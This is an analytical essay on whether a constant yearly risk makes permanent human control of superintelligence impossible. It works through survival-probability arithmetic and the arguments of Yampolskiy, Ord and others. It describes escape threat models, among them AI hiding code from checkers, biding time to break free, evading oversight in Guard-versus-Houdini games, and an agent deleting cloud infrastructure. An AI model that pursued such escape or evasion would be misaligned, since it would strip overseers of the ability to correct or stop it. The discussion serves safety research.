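# Does a small yearly risk make permanent control of superintelligence impossible?

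## What permanent control means and how repeated risk adds up

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Many people who think about AI safety hold that if anyone builds it, humans must control it permanently. One reason to doubt that they can is arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the AI's goals. Suppose that humans have a small chance each year of losing control beyond recovery. They might reasonably accept that risk for one year, but if they face it every year indefinitely, the total risk may come close to certainty. Whether it does depends on what counts as losing control and on how the yearly risk changes over time.

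In *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, a speech at the Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how we can "retain power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves". Russell (2024) asked again in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, and answered, "Obviously, we can't." His reason, which he traces to Alan Turing, is that human power over the world comes from intelligence, so more intelligent systems would be more powerful than humans, and the weaker party cannot expect to keep control indefinitely. He still wants machines that serve human interests while remaining unsure what those interests are, and that therefore let people switch them off. The argument from repeated risk depends instead on yearly odds, and it could succeed even if humans were very likely to keep control in every year.

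### What control is

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. It distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence, which does most cognitive work about as well as humans do. A system that far surpassed humans at nearly all cognitive work would not meet this definition of superintelligence, but it would raise the same problem.

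"Control" is harder to define. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it misbehaves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes the danger as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Combining these, control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct and stop an AI system. The ability has to last because an operator can have control now and still be on the way to losing it, for example if they can switch a system off today but will not dare to next year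 because hospitals and power grids will depend on it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses less on what the AI does and more on what people can still do. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the freedom to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the environment, and human or machine subordinates whose own goals fit well enough with the larger one. The paper's running example is a delivery company, which doesn't steer each truck but is in control as long as it can decide what should arrive where and the parcels do arrive. Under this definition, humans might keep control of what they care about without directing every AI system in detail. They might also lose control through disruption alone, without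 any AI having gained it.

Chin and colleagues add that nobody ever has absolute control, since no goal is certain, no loop runs perfectly and no system has an answer to every disturbance. If control meant a guarantee, nobody would ever have controlled anything, and the claim that humans cannot control superintelligence forever would be true but trivial. Control therefore has to allow for occasional failures, and the difficulty in adding up the risk of losing it is in saying which failures would end it.

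### Lapses and permanent loss

Chin and colleagues recount that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. In one sense this was plainly a loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes further and counts even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as, technically, a loss of control event. But if the argument is about such episodes, there is nothing to calculate, because they have already happened and humanity has survived them.

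A permanent loss of control is a failure from which humans cannot recover, unlike a lapse, which people may still notice and repair. In this argument, the yearly risk that adds up is the risk of permanent loss.

Published definitions of loss of control tend to cover both lapses and permanent losses. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a classification on this distinction. If recovery is extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. If recovery is impossible, such plans are useless and all the effort has to go into prevention. For the purpose of adding up risk, an extremely costly loss still counts as a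 lapse, even though Gruetzemacher's last-resort measures include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage. This is because people who regain control after such a disaster face the same risk again the following year, whereas after a permanent loss there are no further yearly risks to add.

Permanent loss of control is also different from extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks scenarios by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Its top category, "strict" loss of control, covers only events that are both maximally severe and permanent, and its example is human extinction. The arithmetic of repeated risk applies more broadly, to any permanent loss of control. Gruetzemacher notes that an irrecoverable loss could also leave people alive but marginal, no longer able to change how their world is arranged.

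A lapse can turn into a permanent loss. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck that skids on a wet road: the driver may recover, or the skid may end in a fatal crash. The yearly chance of permanent loss therefore depends on how often serious lapses occur and what share of them are never repaired. In an invented example, if there are ten serious lapses a year and one in 10,000 is beyond repair, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. A world with many alarming incidents could therefore have a lower risk of permanent loss than a quiet one where the first serious lapse would be beyond repair.

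Some losses of control have no obvious date. Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus includes cases in which humans passively cede control and cases in which AI systems gradually acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence. The yearly risk calculation can still count these losses if we date each one to the year after which it could no longer be reversed, even if nobody noticed at the time.

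Permanent control means that a permanent loss of control never happens. Most safety engineering has to work only for a limited time, because a flight lands and a reactor eventually closes. Permanent control has no end date, so humans would have to avoid a permanent loss every year. Stix and colleagues describe something similar when they recommend holding the danger in "perennial suspension" and call each deployment of a highly advanced system "a roll of the dice" unless the chance of misalignment or malfunction is zero. They do not estimate the odds, but it is easy to calculate how a repeated risk adds up.

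### From one year to many

LibreTexts' *Failure Rates and Survival Probabilities*, a textbook section on infrastructure, defines the failure rate as the likelihood that a component will fail in the next interval, given that it has not failed so far. It adds that a road may count as having failed when it no longer gives the desired service, even if cars can still drive on it slowly. A failure rate is meaningful only once failure is defined, and for control of superintelligence, failure means permanent loss of control.

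The hazard rate is the chance of permanent loss in one period, given that control has lasted until then. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% every year. At the start, the chance that control will be lost in year 200 is only about 0.14%, because it will probably have been lost before then. But if control does last until year 200, the chance of losing it that year is still 1%.

The survival probability is the chance that control has lasted through a given number of periods. It corresponds to the survivor function, which *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* defines as the probability that an item is still functioning at a given time. Cumulative risk is the chance that permanent loss happens at some point during those periods, which is one minus the survival probability.

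Call the hazard rate p and let the period be a year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p. To get through two years, humans must get through the first and then, having done so, the second, so the two chances multiply: (1 − p) × (1 − p). Each further year contributes one more factor. After n years:

survival probability = (1 − p)^n

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of still having control is 99% after one year and 98.01% after two. So the cumulative risk after two years is 1.99% rather than 2%, because control lost permanently in the first year cannot be lost again in the second. The difference is trivial over a few years, but over centuries, adding 1% for each year would give a total above 100%.

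| Yearly risk | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% | 63% |

The yearly figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured p, and informed people disagree enormously about it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, records that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome.

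The same numbers recur along the diagonals of the table because, when the yearly risk p is small and constant, the chance of survival over n years depends almost entirely on p times n. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the general rule that survival equals e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated so far and e is about 2.718. For a small, constant yearly risk, H is very nearly p times n. So 1% a year for 100 years, 0.1% for 1,000 and 0.01% for 10,000 all come to H = 1 and leave a survival probability of about 37%. Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth allows ten times as many years at the same total risk. While p times n is still well below one, the cumulative risk is roughly p times n itself. The control half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has dropped to one half, is about 69 years at 1% a year.

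### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes only that the hazard rate p, the chance of losing control in a given year if control has survived until then, is the same every year. The years need not be independent, because p already takes past survival into account. If the risk varies from year to year, multiplying the separate factors, (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) and so on, still gives an exact result.

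Constant risk is still a strong assumption, since it makes the 900th year exactly as dangerous as the first. It means that people learn nothing from a century of practice that makes the next century safer, that the systems never become harder to handle, and that the institutions in charge never decay. I doubt anyone expects the future to go this way.

 It serves as a yardstick, and the real dispute is over which way the true risk departs from it.

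The popular claim that any nonzero risk means eventual loss is correct if the risk is constant. With a yearly risk of p, the chance of keeping control for n years is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows without limit, however small p is. The claim requires unlimited time and a yearly risk that doesn't fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total small. Stix and colleagues may be right that every deployment is a roll of the dice, but the danger over a limited period depends on the risk of each roll. One roll a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control gives a total risk of about 1% over a century.

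Over any period that people actually plan for, the chance of keeping control depends on the size of the yearly risk, p. A yearly risk of 1% makes loss of control probable within 100 years, while a yearly risk of 0.01% leaves only a remote chance of it. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 1,000 years requires a constant yearly risk of no more than about one in 100,000. Over 10,000 years the limit drops to about one in a million, and over unlimited time no constant yearly risk above zero is small enough.

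## The argument that control would eventually be lost

The yearly risk does not have to stay constant, so anyone who argues that humans would eventually lose control has to explain why people could not keep reducing that risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the best-known attempt. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to perpetual motion.

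### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), the host asked how likely superintelligence was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers may do well with the next few models, but the systems keep improving and learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter people who want to misuse them. He argued that the most complex software ever made would have to be free of bugs on the first try and stay that way "for a hundred years or more".

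The argument works only if the bugs in question are fatal. Yampolskiy contrasts superintelligence with ordinary cybersecurity, where the victim of a hack can get a new password and credit card. He grants that banks, casinos and Bitcoin have stayed secure enough to work despite bugs in their software. He thinks superintelligence would allow no second chance, so he treats any serious lapse as a permanent loss. Experience with software shows that bugs are common, but not that any of them is beyond repair.

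Fridman asked whether defenders could anticipate attacks, as they do in computer security. Yampolskiy replied that they could keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence would grow too wide and because a defender has to cover every weak point while an attacker needs only one. If he is right about the gap, the yearly risk would rise as the systems improve, and the constant-risk formula would underestimate the chance of losing control.

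Yampolskiy had already stated the general idea more strongly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he wrote that every security system eventually fails and that anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer". He calls this the Fundamental Thesis of Security. No observation could refute it, since a system that still works may fail later. It also does not specify how long a system will last before it fails. Eventual failure hardly matters for most purposes. A safe, for example, only has to keep burglars out until its owner empties it. Permanent control has no such end point, so the thesis, if true, would rule it out.

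Yampolskiy once proposed proving that a system is safe before switching it on, but he later decided that this would not be enough. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that more effort can raise confidence to 99.9% and beyond, but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a century will still run into a problem.

These two numbers don't combine as easily as he suggests. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that a proof covering every decision is sound. If it is sound, the last decision is as safe as the first. If it isn't, the flaw was there from the start. Running the system for longer cannot push the chance of trouble from this source above 0.1%. For the risk to accumulate, each decision must bring some new danger of its own, such as a hardware fault or a situation that the proof left out. (Whether to count such dangers per decision or per year is a separate question.)

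Self-modification is a better reason to expect the risk to accumulate. A proof about fixed code doesn't cover the code that replaces it, so a system that keeps rewriting itself needs a new proof for every version. If each version has a new 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that every version so far has been sound falls to one half after 693 versions. Yampolskiy adds that such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, out of the checkers' reach. The checking software would also need checking, as would any software used to check it.

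*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar case formally. A safety certificate covers a system only as it stands, so every change requires a new one. According to the paper, there is no general way to work out the new certificate before the change, and if engineers do it afterwards, the modified system is already running without one. A series of certificates therefore never guarantees that the system will stay safe. Having another AI do the checking doesn't help, because the same problem recurs at each level of supervision. These results limit what anyone can guarantee, but a system without a certificate may still be safe, and a theorem that rules out a general guarantee doesn't give the probability of failure.

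Fridman's main objection was that AI improves step by step, so people would see the dangers on a small scale first and build defences. He could not see how a tool that helps with emails would give way to one that destroys civilisation without any warning in between. Yampolskiy replied that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and that a system planning to break free might wait for years while it gathered resources. He also compared small accidents to vaccines, because people who get through them conclude that the danger is bearable and carry on. Fridman therefore expects the hazard rate to fall as people gain experience, which Yampolskiy doubts, but neither had data on the point.

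Yampolskiy has since become more categorical. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification on 1 September 2026, he said that a perpetual safety machine must never have "a single slip up", however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it, and that confining the system only gives people more time. When the host asked about his estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause human extinction, he said the figure expresses his view that permanent control is impossible. He compared the question to asking for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero, and said the nines in his figure do not correspond to any property of a model.

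This argument differs from the one about repeated risk. He said that if people build general superintelligence, they will be unable to control it, and that it will then be a matter of time before it decides to do something with them. On that view humans never have control, so there is no yearly risk of losing it, and the waiting time he mentions is the time between building the superintelligence and the harm. His 2024 remark that people could keep up for a while fits the argument from repeated risk much better. Either way, he concludes that nobody should ever build it.

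### The premises of his argument

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed the 2024 version premise by premise. They had language models extract the arguments about AI from hundreds of episodes of Fridman's podcast and label each premise by type. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196. For Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, the method produced eight premises:

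| Premise | Type |
|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | Fact |
| Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine | Definition |
| AI systems will keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, in contact with the world and with hostile people | Forecast |
| Existential risks allow no second chance | Fact |
| Guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without bugs, and keeping it that way for a century or more | Causal claim |
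| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | Fact, left unstated |
| Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it | Fact |
| A self-modifying system can always store code outside itself, which defeats any guarantee | Causal claim |

The labels record how the speaker presents each premise, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any premise is true. In their reconstruction, the premises form a single nested argument and support the conclusion only together, so a critic who refutes one premise defeats the argument as it stands.

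The unstated premise is weaker than it looks, because software has existed for less than a century and nobody has had the chance to keep any of it free of bugs for a hundred years. Even if people found bugs in every old program, this would matter for permanent control only if some bugs in the control of superintelligence were fatal. The argument relies on the premise about second chances to establish that some would be.

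There is a bigger gap between the premises and the claim that humans will lose control. None of the eight premises gives a probability of failure or a reason why that probability must stay above a particular level. At most, they show that nobody can guarantee permanent control, but people live with many things that nobody can guarantee, and some of them last.

Koçak and colleagues also compared this argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks that people can manage the catastrophic risks. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology is relevant to dangers that allow no recovery. Such disagreements are typical. In the podcast's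 pairs of opposing arguments on existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, and only 19% about present facts. More information about today's systems would therefore not resolve most of the dispute.

### A machine that never stops learning

*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from a remark by Yampolskiy and tries to explain why control would gradually be lost. It describes a hypothetical perpetual learning machine, which keeps changing its own internals in response to the world, well enough to keep itself running. Each change opens up many possible further changes. If only a tiny fraction of the paths that keep the machine running are also safe for something it doesn't need, such as the human population, the essay suggests that the machine will eventually end up on an unsafe path.

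Unlike a perpetual motion machine, which would run down as it lost energy to its surroundings, the learning machine would keep running but gradually stop working as its designers intended. Engineers could build in mechanisms to correct it. The essay argues that even if the most important code hardly ever changed, hidden changes spread across the rest of the system could still carry the machine off course. Some of these changes would come from outside, because the parts that remain are those that happen to keep the machine going in its environment.

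Whether the machine eventually reaches a fatal state depends on how likely each change is to take it from a safe state to a fatal one, not just on how rare safe states are. Very few strings of letters are English sentences, yet an editor can revise a book for years without turning it into gibberish, because editors don't change letters at random. If the chance of a fatal change never drops below some fixed level, however small, the machine will almost certainly reach a fatal state eventually. If the chance keeps shrinking, the machine may never reach one, even though safe states are rare. The rest of the argument depends on the essay's claim that correction would fail because of "the complex evolutionary dynamics involved", but the essay doesn't derive that claim.

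One reader replied that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic would apply to humanity's control of itself. This is a good test of the argument, because if endless learning and rare safe states were enough to guarantee disaster, people would be heading for one whether or not they built AI. The essay has a partial answer, which is that the machine, unlike humanity, could carry on without humans. That may be a reason to expect a higher risk from the machine, but it doesn't show that the risk has a lower limit above zero.

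The essay's notes acknowledge that no machine will run for ever and describe the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine in physics textbooks. In practice the essay is about a period of hundreds of years, over which the outcome depends on the size of the yearly risk.

### The control half-life

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) give a formula that includes the size of the risk. They study a method in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. To see how the odds change with ability, they had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from, for example, hiding a flaw in computer code or, in a role-play, escaping the company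 that built it.

They then estimated how well this stepwise method would work against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, on a rating scale like the one for chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would win about one game in eleven. Oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing, and 9.4% of the time in the escape role-play. The researchers prompted the models to act as adversaries in simple games, so these rates are not estimates for real systems.

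In a closing passage on future research, Engels and colleagues ask what would follow if such tests of oversight came round at regular intervals. They write p for the chance that powerful AI escapes human control at one test and call it the Compton constant. The name refers to a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have backed the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The time between tests is τ (the Greek letter tau). By time t there have been t/τ tests, and if any single failure means permanent loss, humans must pass all of them:

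P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Here P(t) is the chance that humans still have control at time t. With τ equal to one year, this is the survival formula from the previous section. To find the control half-life, set P(t) equal to one half:

(1 − p)^(t/τ) = 1/2

Taking logarithms of both sides gives (t/τ) × log(1 − p) = log(1/2), and therefore:

control half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

When p is small, this is very close to 0.69 × τ / p. The half-life is proportional to τ, so tests that come twelve times as often make it twelve times shorter:

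| Chance of failure at each test (p) | One test a month | One test a year | One test every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 months | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| 1% | 5.7 years | 69 years | 690 years |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 693 years | 6,928 years |

A test in this model is an occasion on which control is at stake, such as the arrival of a stronger system that the existing ones must oversee. Inspecting the same system more often adds no tests of this kind, so the table gives no reason to check on AI systems less often. If new systems arrived less often but each was a bigger leap, the half-life could rise or fall, because τ would be longer but p might be larger. In the games, the chance of successful oversight generally fell as the gap widened. Engels and colleagues say only that wise policy and system design may be able to make the tests much less frequent.

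The p in the formula must also be the chance that a single test ends in a failure people cannot repair. Engels and colleagues mention that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put p at 10–20%. If an estimate like that covers the whole future, it already includes every later test, and using it as the risk of each test would count the same danger many times. Including repairable failures would overstate the risk too. With yearly tests, a 10% chance of failure in each, and one failure in a hundred beyond repair, the half-life is 693 years, compared with 6.6 years if every failure were permanent.

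Engels and colleagues present all this as an illustration of what later research might measure. They do not forecast a half-life, and they give no evidence that p or τ would stay constant for decades. They cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors, which limits the yearly chance of core damage to less than 1 in 10,000. If the yearly risk of permanently losing control were exactly 1 in 10,000, the control half-life would be about 6,900 years.

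### Why the conclusion follows, and who rejects which premise

The strongest version of the argument doesn't need a constant risk. It needs three premises:

1. Humans must keep control of superintelligence for an unlimited time.
2. The yearly chance of losing control has a risk floor: a level above zero, f, below which it never falls.
3. Humans can never regain control once they have lost it.

Together, the risk floor and irreversibility mean that the hazard rate is always at least f. The chance of keeping control for n years is therefore at most (1 − f)^n, even if the risk varies from year to year. This upper bound approaches zero as n grows, so the probability of permanently losing control is 100% given unlimited time.

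The argument is valid, but very little follows from it about when control would be lost. If the risk never falls below 1 in 100,000 a year, it could take as long as 69,000 years for the chance that control has been lost to reach 50%. Someone could accept all three premises and still think it very unlikely that anyone now alive will see control lost.

LeCun rejects the premise that a loss of control would be irreversible, at least for the failures he expects, because he thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. If he is right, humans might lose control many times and regain it each time. Others reject the premise that control must last forever, because they want humans to keep it only until it is safe to give up. Yampolskiy accepts the argument and concludes that humans should never put themselves in a position where they need permanent control.

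The premise of a risk floor needs the most support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, rejected it in effect when he wrote that an AI could, "in principle and in difficult practice", improve itself while knowably keeping its preferences stable. He was much less hopeful that anyone would manage this in time. Fridman also rejects the premise when he calls safety an engineering problem that people will learn to solve. Yampolskiy's case against perfect safety doesn't refute either view, because it shows at most that the risk is never zero, which would also be true of a risk that halved every year and so had no floor.

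### Whether perpetual motion is a fair comparison

Physicists can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it, because any such machine would break the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. The comparison with permanent control would be enough to establish the risk floor only if a similar law applied to AI. Under that law, every method of control, including those that nobody has thought of yet, would leave a risk that people cannot keep reducing.

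Yampolskiy cites the law of requisite variety as a reason that control would fail. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved this law, which is roughly that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. Ashby compared it to the conservation of energy, from which engineers had learned that perpetual motion was impossible. Yampolskiy adds a related theorem, that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. These results limit what a given regulator can do, but they don't prevent people from extending their own abilities with machines they already trust, and they don't imply that control decays over time.

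He also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no general procedure can test arbitrary programs for properties such as safety. He concedes that designers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs, since they can try to build one whose safety they can prove, but he thinks they probably won't. A leading AI conference drew more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop drew about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he estimates about a 9% chance that a safety-minded group will build the first general AI. That may be a good reason to worry, but it depends on how many researchers work on safety, so it isn't a fixed limit like conservation of energy.

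The comparison with perpetual motion also fails because people can keep putting effort into controlling an AI system, by inspecting it, correcting it and replacing its safeguards. The laws of physics forbid a machine that does work forever without drawing energy from outside, but they allow a clock that someone winds every week. Defenders of the comparison would have to show that the effort to control AI must eventually become inadequate.

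In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that one way to prove impossibility would be to show that an AI cannot modify itself many times with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". This is the right standard, because it concerns the total risk over all the changes. The proof in the 2020 paper instead tries to show that humans cannot have both safety and control with 100% certainty. One of its steps uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine cannot consistently obey or disobey. This paradox shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but it has no bearing on how often a machine would escape. In a September 2026 interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that he was still trying to publish additional proofs.

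## The reply that risk can fall fast enough: existential security

The argument that humans would eventually lose control depends on a risk floor, a level that the yearly risk never falls below. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a future without one. He thinks humanity should aim for existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total over the whole future is small. He doesn't ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible. By existential risk he means any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. AI is only one of the possible causes.

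### Ord's falling series

Ord counts in centuries. If people brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. He calls this an excellent start, but it is only about 5% of the time humanity has already survived. Now let the risk fall by a tenth of itself each century, from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, and so on. The chance of getting through every century is

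99% × 99.1% × 99.19% × … ≈ 90.46%

Humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however long it lasted before reaching an outside limit such as the death of the last stars.

The risks add up to only 1% × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1% × 10 = 10%, so the product doesn't shrink to zero. About two thirds of this risk comes in the first ten centuries. After 22 centuries, the total remaining risk is about 1%.

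Ord suggests treating total existential risk as a budget for the entire future, which each generation draws on and none can refill. Risk can rise in some centuries as long as the total stays within the budget, but high risk early on could use it all up. Ord puts the risk up to 2100 at one in six, which would already exceed a 10% budget.

A constant yearly risk can also fit within a budget if the future is finite. Suppose physics limits the future to a trillion years and the risk is 1 in 100 trillion per year. The total risk is then about 1%. This works only because the yearly risk is so low.

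### How fast the risk has to fall

Ord's series illustrates a general rule that applies to control of AI as well as extinction. As long as the risk of permanently losing control is below 100% in every year, humans have some chance of keeping control forever if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum, and no chance if the sum grows without limit.

The proof starts with the yearly risks, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The chance of getting through a year with risk p is 1 − p, which is never more than e^(−p). The chance of getting through all the years is the product of these yearly chances, so it is never more than e^(−S), where S is the sum of the risks. If S grows without limit, that upper bound shrinks to zero, and so does the chance.

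If S is finite, there is some year after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one loss in those later years can't exceed that sum, so humans have at least an even chance of getting through them. Only a finite number of years come before that point, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the overall chance of survival is above zero.

It is tempting to conclude that any risk that keeps falling towards zero will do, but three paths that all start at about 1% a year show otherwise:

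| How the yearly risk changes | Risk in year 900 | Control lasts 100 years | Control lasts 900 years | Control lasts 9,900 years | Control lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 1% | 37% | 0.01% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/101, 1/102, 1/103 and so on | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% of itself each year | 1 in 840,000 | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

On the middle path, the chance of keeping control for 900 years is (100/101) × (101/102) × … × (999/1,000). Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 100/1,000, or 10%. The risk falls toward zero, yet humans are certain to lose control eventually, because the sum of the yearly risks, 1/101 + 1/102 + 1/103 and so on, grows without limit. On the last path, the risk halves every 69 years, and the yearly risks never add up to more than one.

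The two falling paths look much alike for the first century. By year 100, the yearly risk is 0.5% on one and 0.37% on the other, and the chances of having kept control until then are 50% and 53%. People living then would find it hard to tell which path they were on, though only one leads to certain loss of control.

A finite sum of yearly risks guarantees only that the chance of keeping control forever is above zero. When the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, the sum is the starting risk divided by that percentage. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, the sum is 0.1 and the chance of keeping control forever is about 90%. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the sum is 10, which is also finite, but the chance is below 0.005%.

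The risk can also fall more slowly than exponentially. If the yearly risk is 100/k², with k rising by one each year from 101, it also starts near 1% and leaves about a 37% chance that control is never lost. This risk falls with the inverse square of time. A risk that fell only in inverse proportion to time would fall too slowly to leave any chance of permanent control.

### Why the risk might keep falling

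Ord thinks people could keep lowering the risk without working ever harder, because some of the work lasts. A better understanding of the dangers, institutions that manage them, and a more patient and prudent civilisation would all protect later centuries too. If each century's work removed a tenth of the risk in that century and in all later ones, the same effort each century would produce his series. Wholly new dangers every century would require ever more work, but he adds that the supply of new man-made ones may be limited, since technology may reach a ceiling.

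People would still have to choose to do this work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to think people might. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology keeps advancing. Humanity has a chance of surviving only if the area under the hazard rate curve over time is finite, which is the continuous form of the finite-sum condition.

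If the hazard rate stays high or falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. If the rate falls fast enough for the area under its curve to be finite, faster progress makes that area smaller, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In this model, permanently halting technology would also make catastrophe certain, because it would fix the hazard rate at its current level.

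This leaves open whether more advanced technology really is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore build a second model in which new technology always adds danger, but people can spend some of the wealth it brings on safety:

hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for protection or banning risky methods. The constant c sets the scale, and α and β set how strongly the risk responds to technology and to consumption.

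In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consuming the same amount as before, x halves. That alone would cut the risk to a quarter, but the doubling of technology also doubles the risk, so it halves overall. The risk falls only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

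How much a planner would spend depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and consumption alone cannot raise well-being above a certain limit. A rich society then gains more from making its survival likelier than from consuming more.

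The long-run outcome depends on which side of 1 γ lies:

- Below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero, so catastrophe is certain.
- At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is the middle path in the table above, and it is too slow.
- Above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a fixed share of itself each year, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever.

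Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. In that case the risk may rise while people are poor and have less to lose, then fall as they grow rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today, rises for another 25 years to a little under 0.2%, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. According to their formulas, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4% of its value each year. Even that requires the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy to shrink by 1.2% a year, to about 30% after a century. Their consumption would still grow, but by 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

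The planner in this model always makes the best choice, given an ordinary degree of impatience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen without such a planner. Suppose that safety measures cut the risk in proportion to 1/t² on a fixed schedule, while advancing technology raises it in proportion to t^k. The yearly risk is then proportional to t^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance of surviving forever. If faster progress raises k to 1.5 and the safety measures stay the same, the risk still falls every year, in proportion to 1/√t, but the chance of surviving forever is zero.

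### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts this kind of arithmetic and asks what reason there is to expect such a fall. The idea that humanity is in a dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called this period the time of perils. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the idea because many people who want to prioritize existential risk seem to need it. They often put the risk this century at around 20%. If it stayed there, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, and saving it from one danger now would add little. For the future to be as valuable as they say, the risk has to be high now and very low later.

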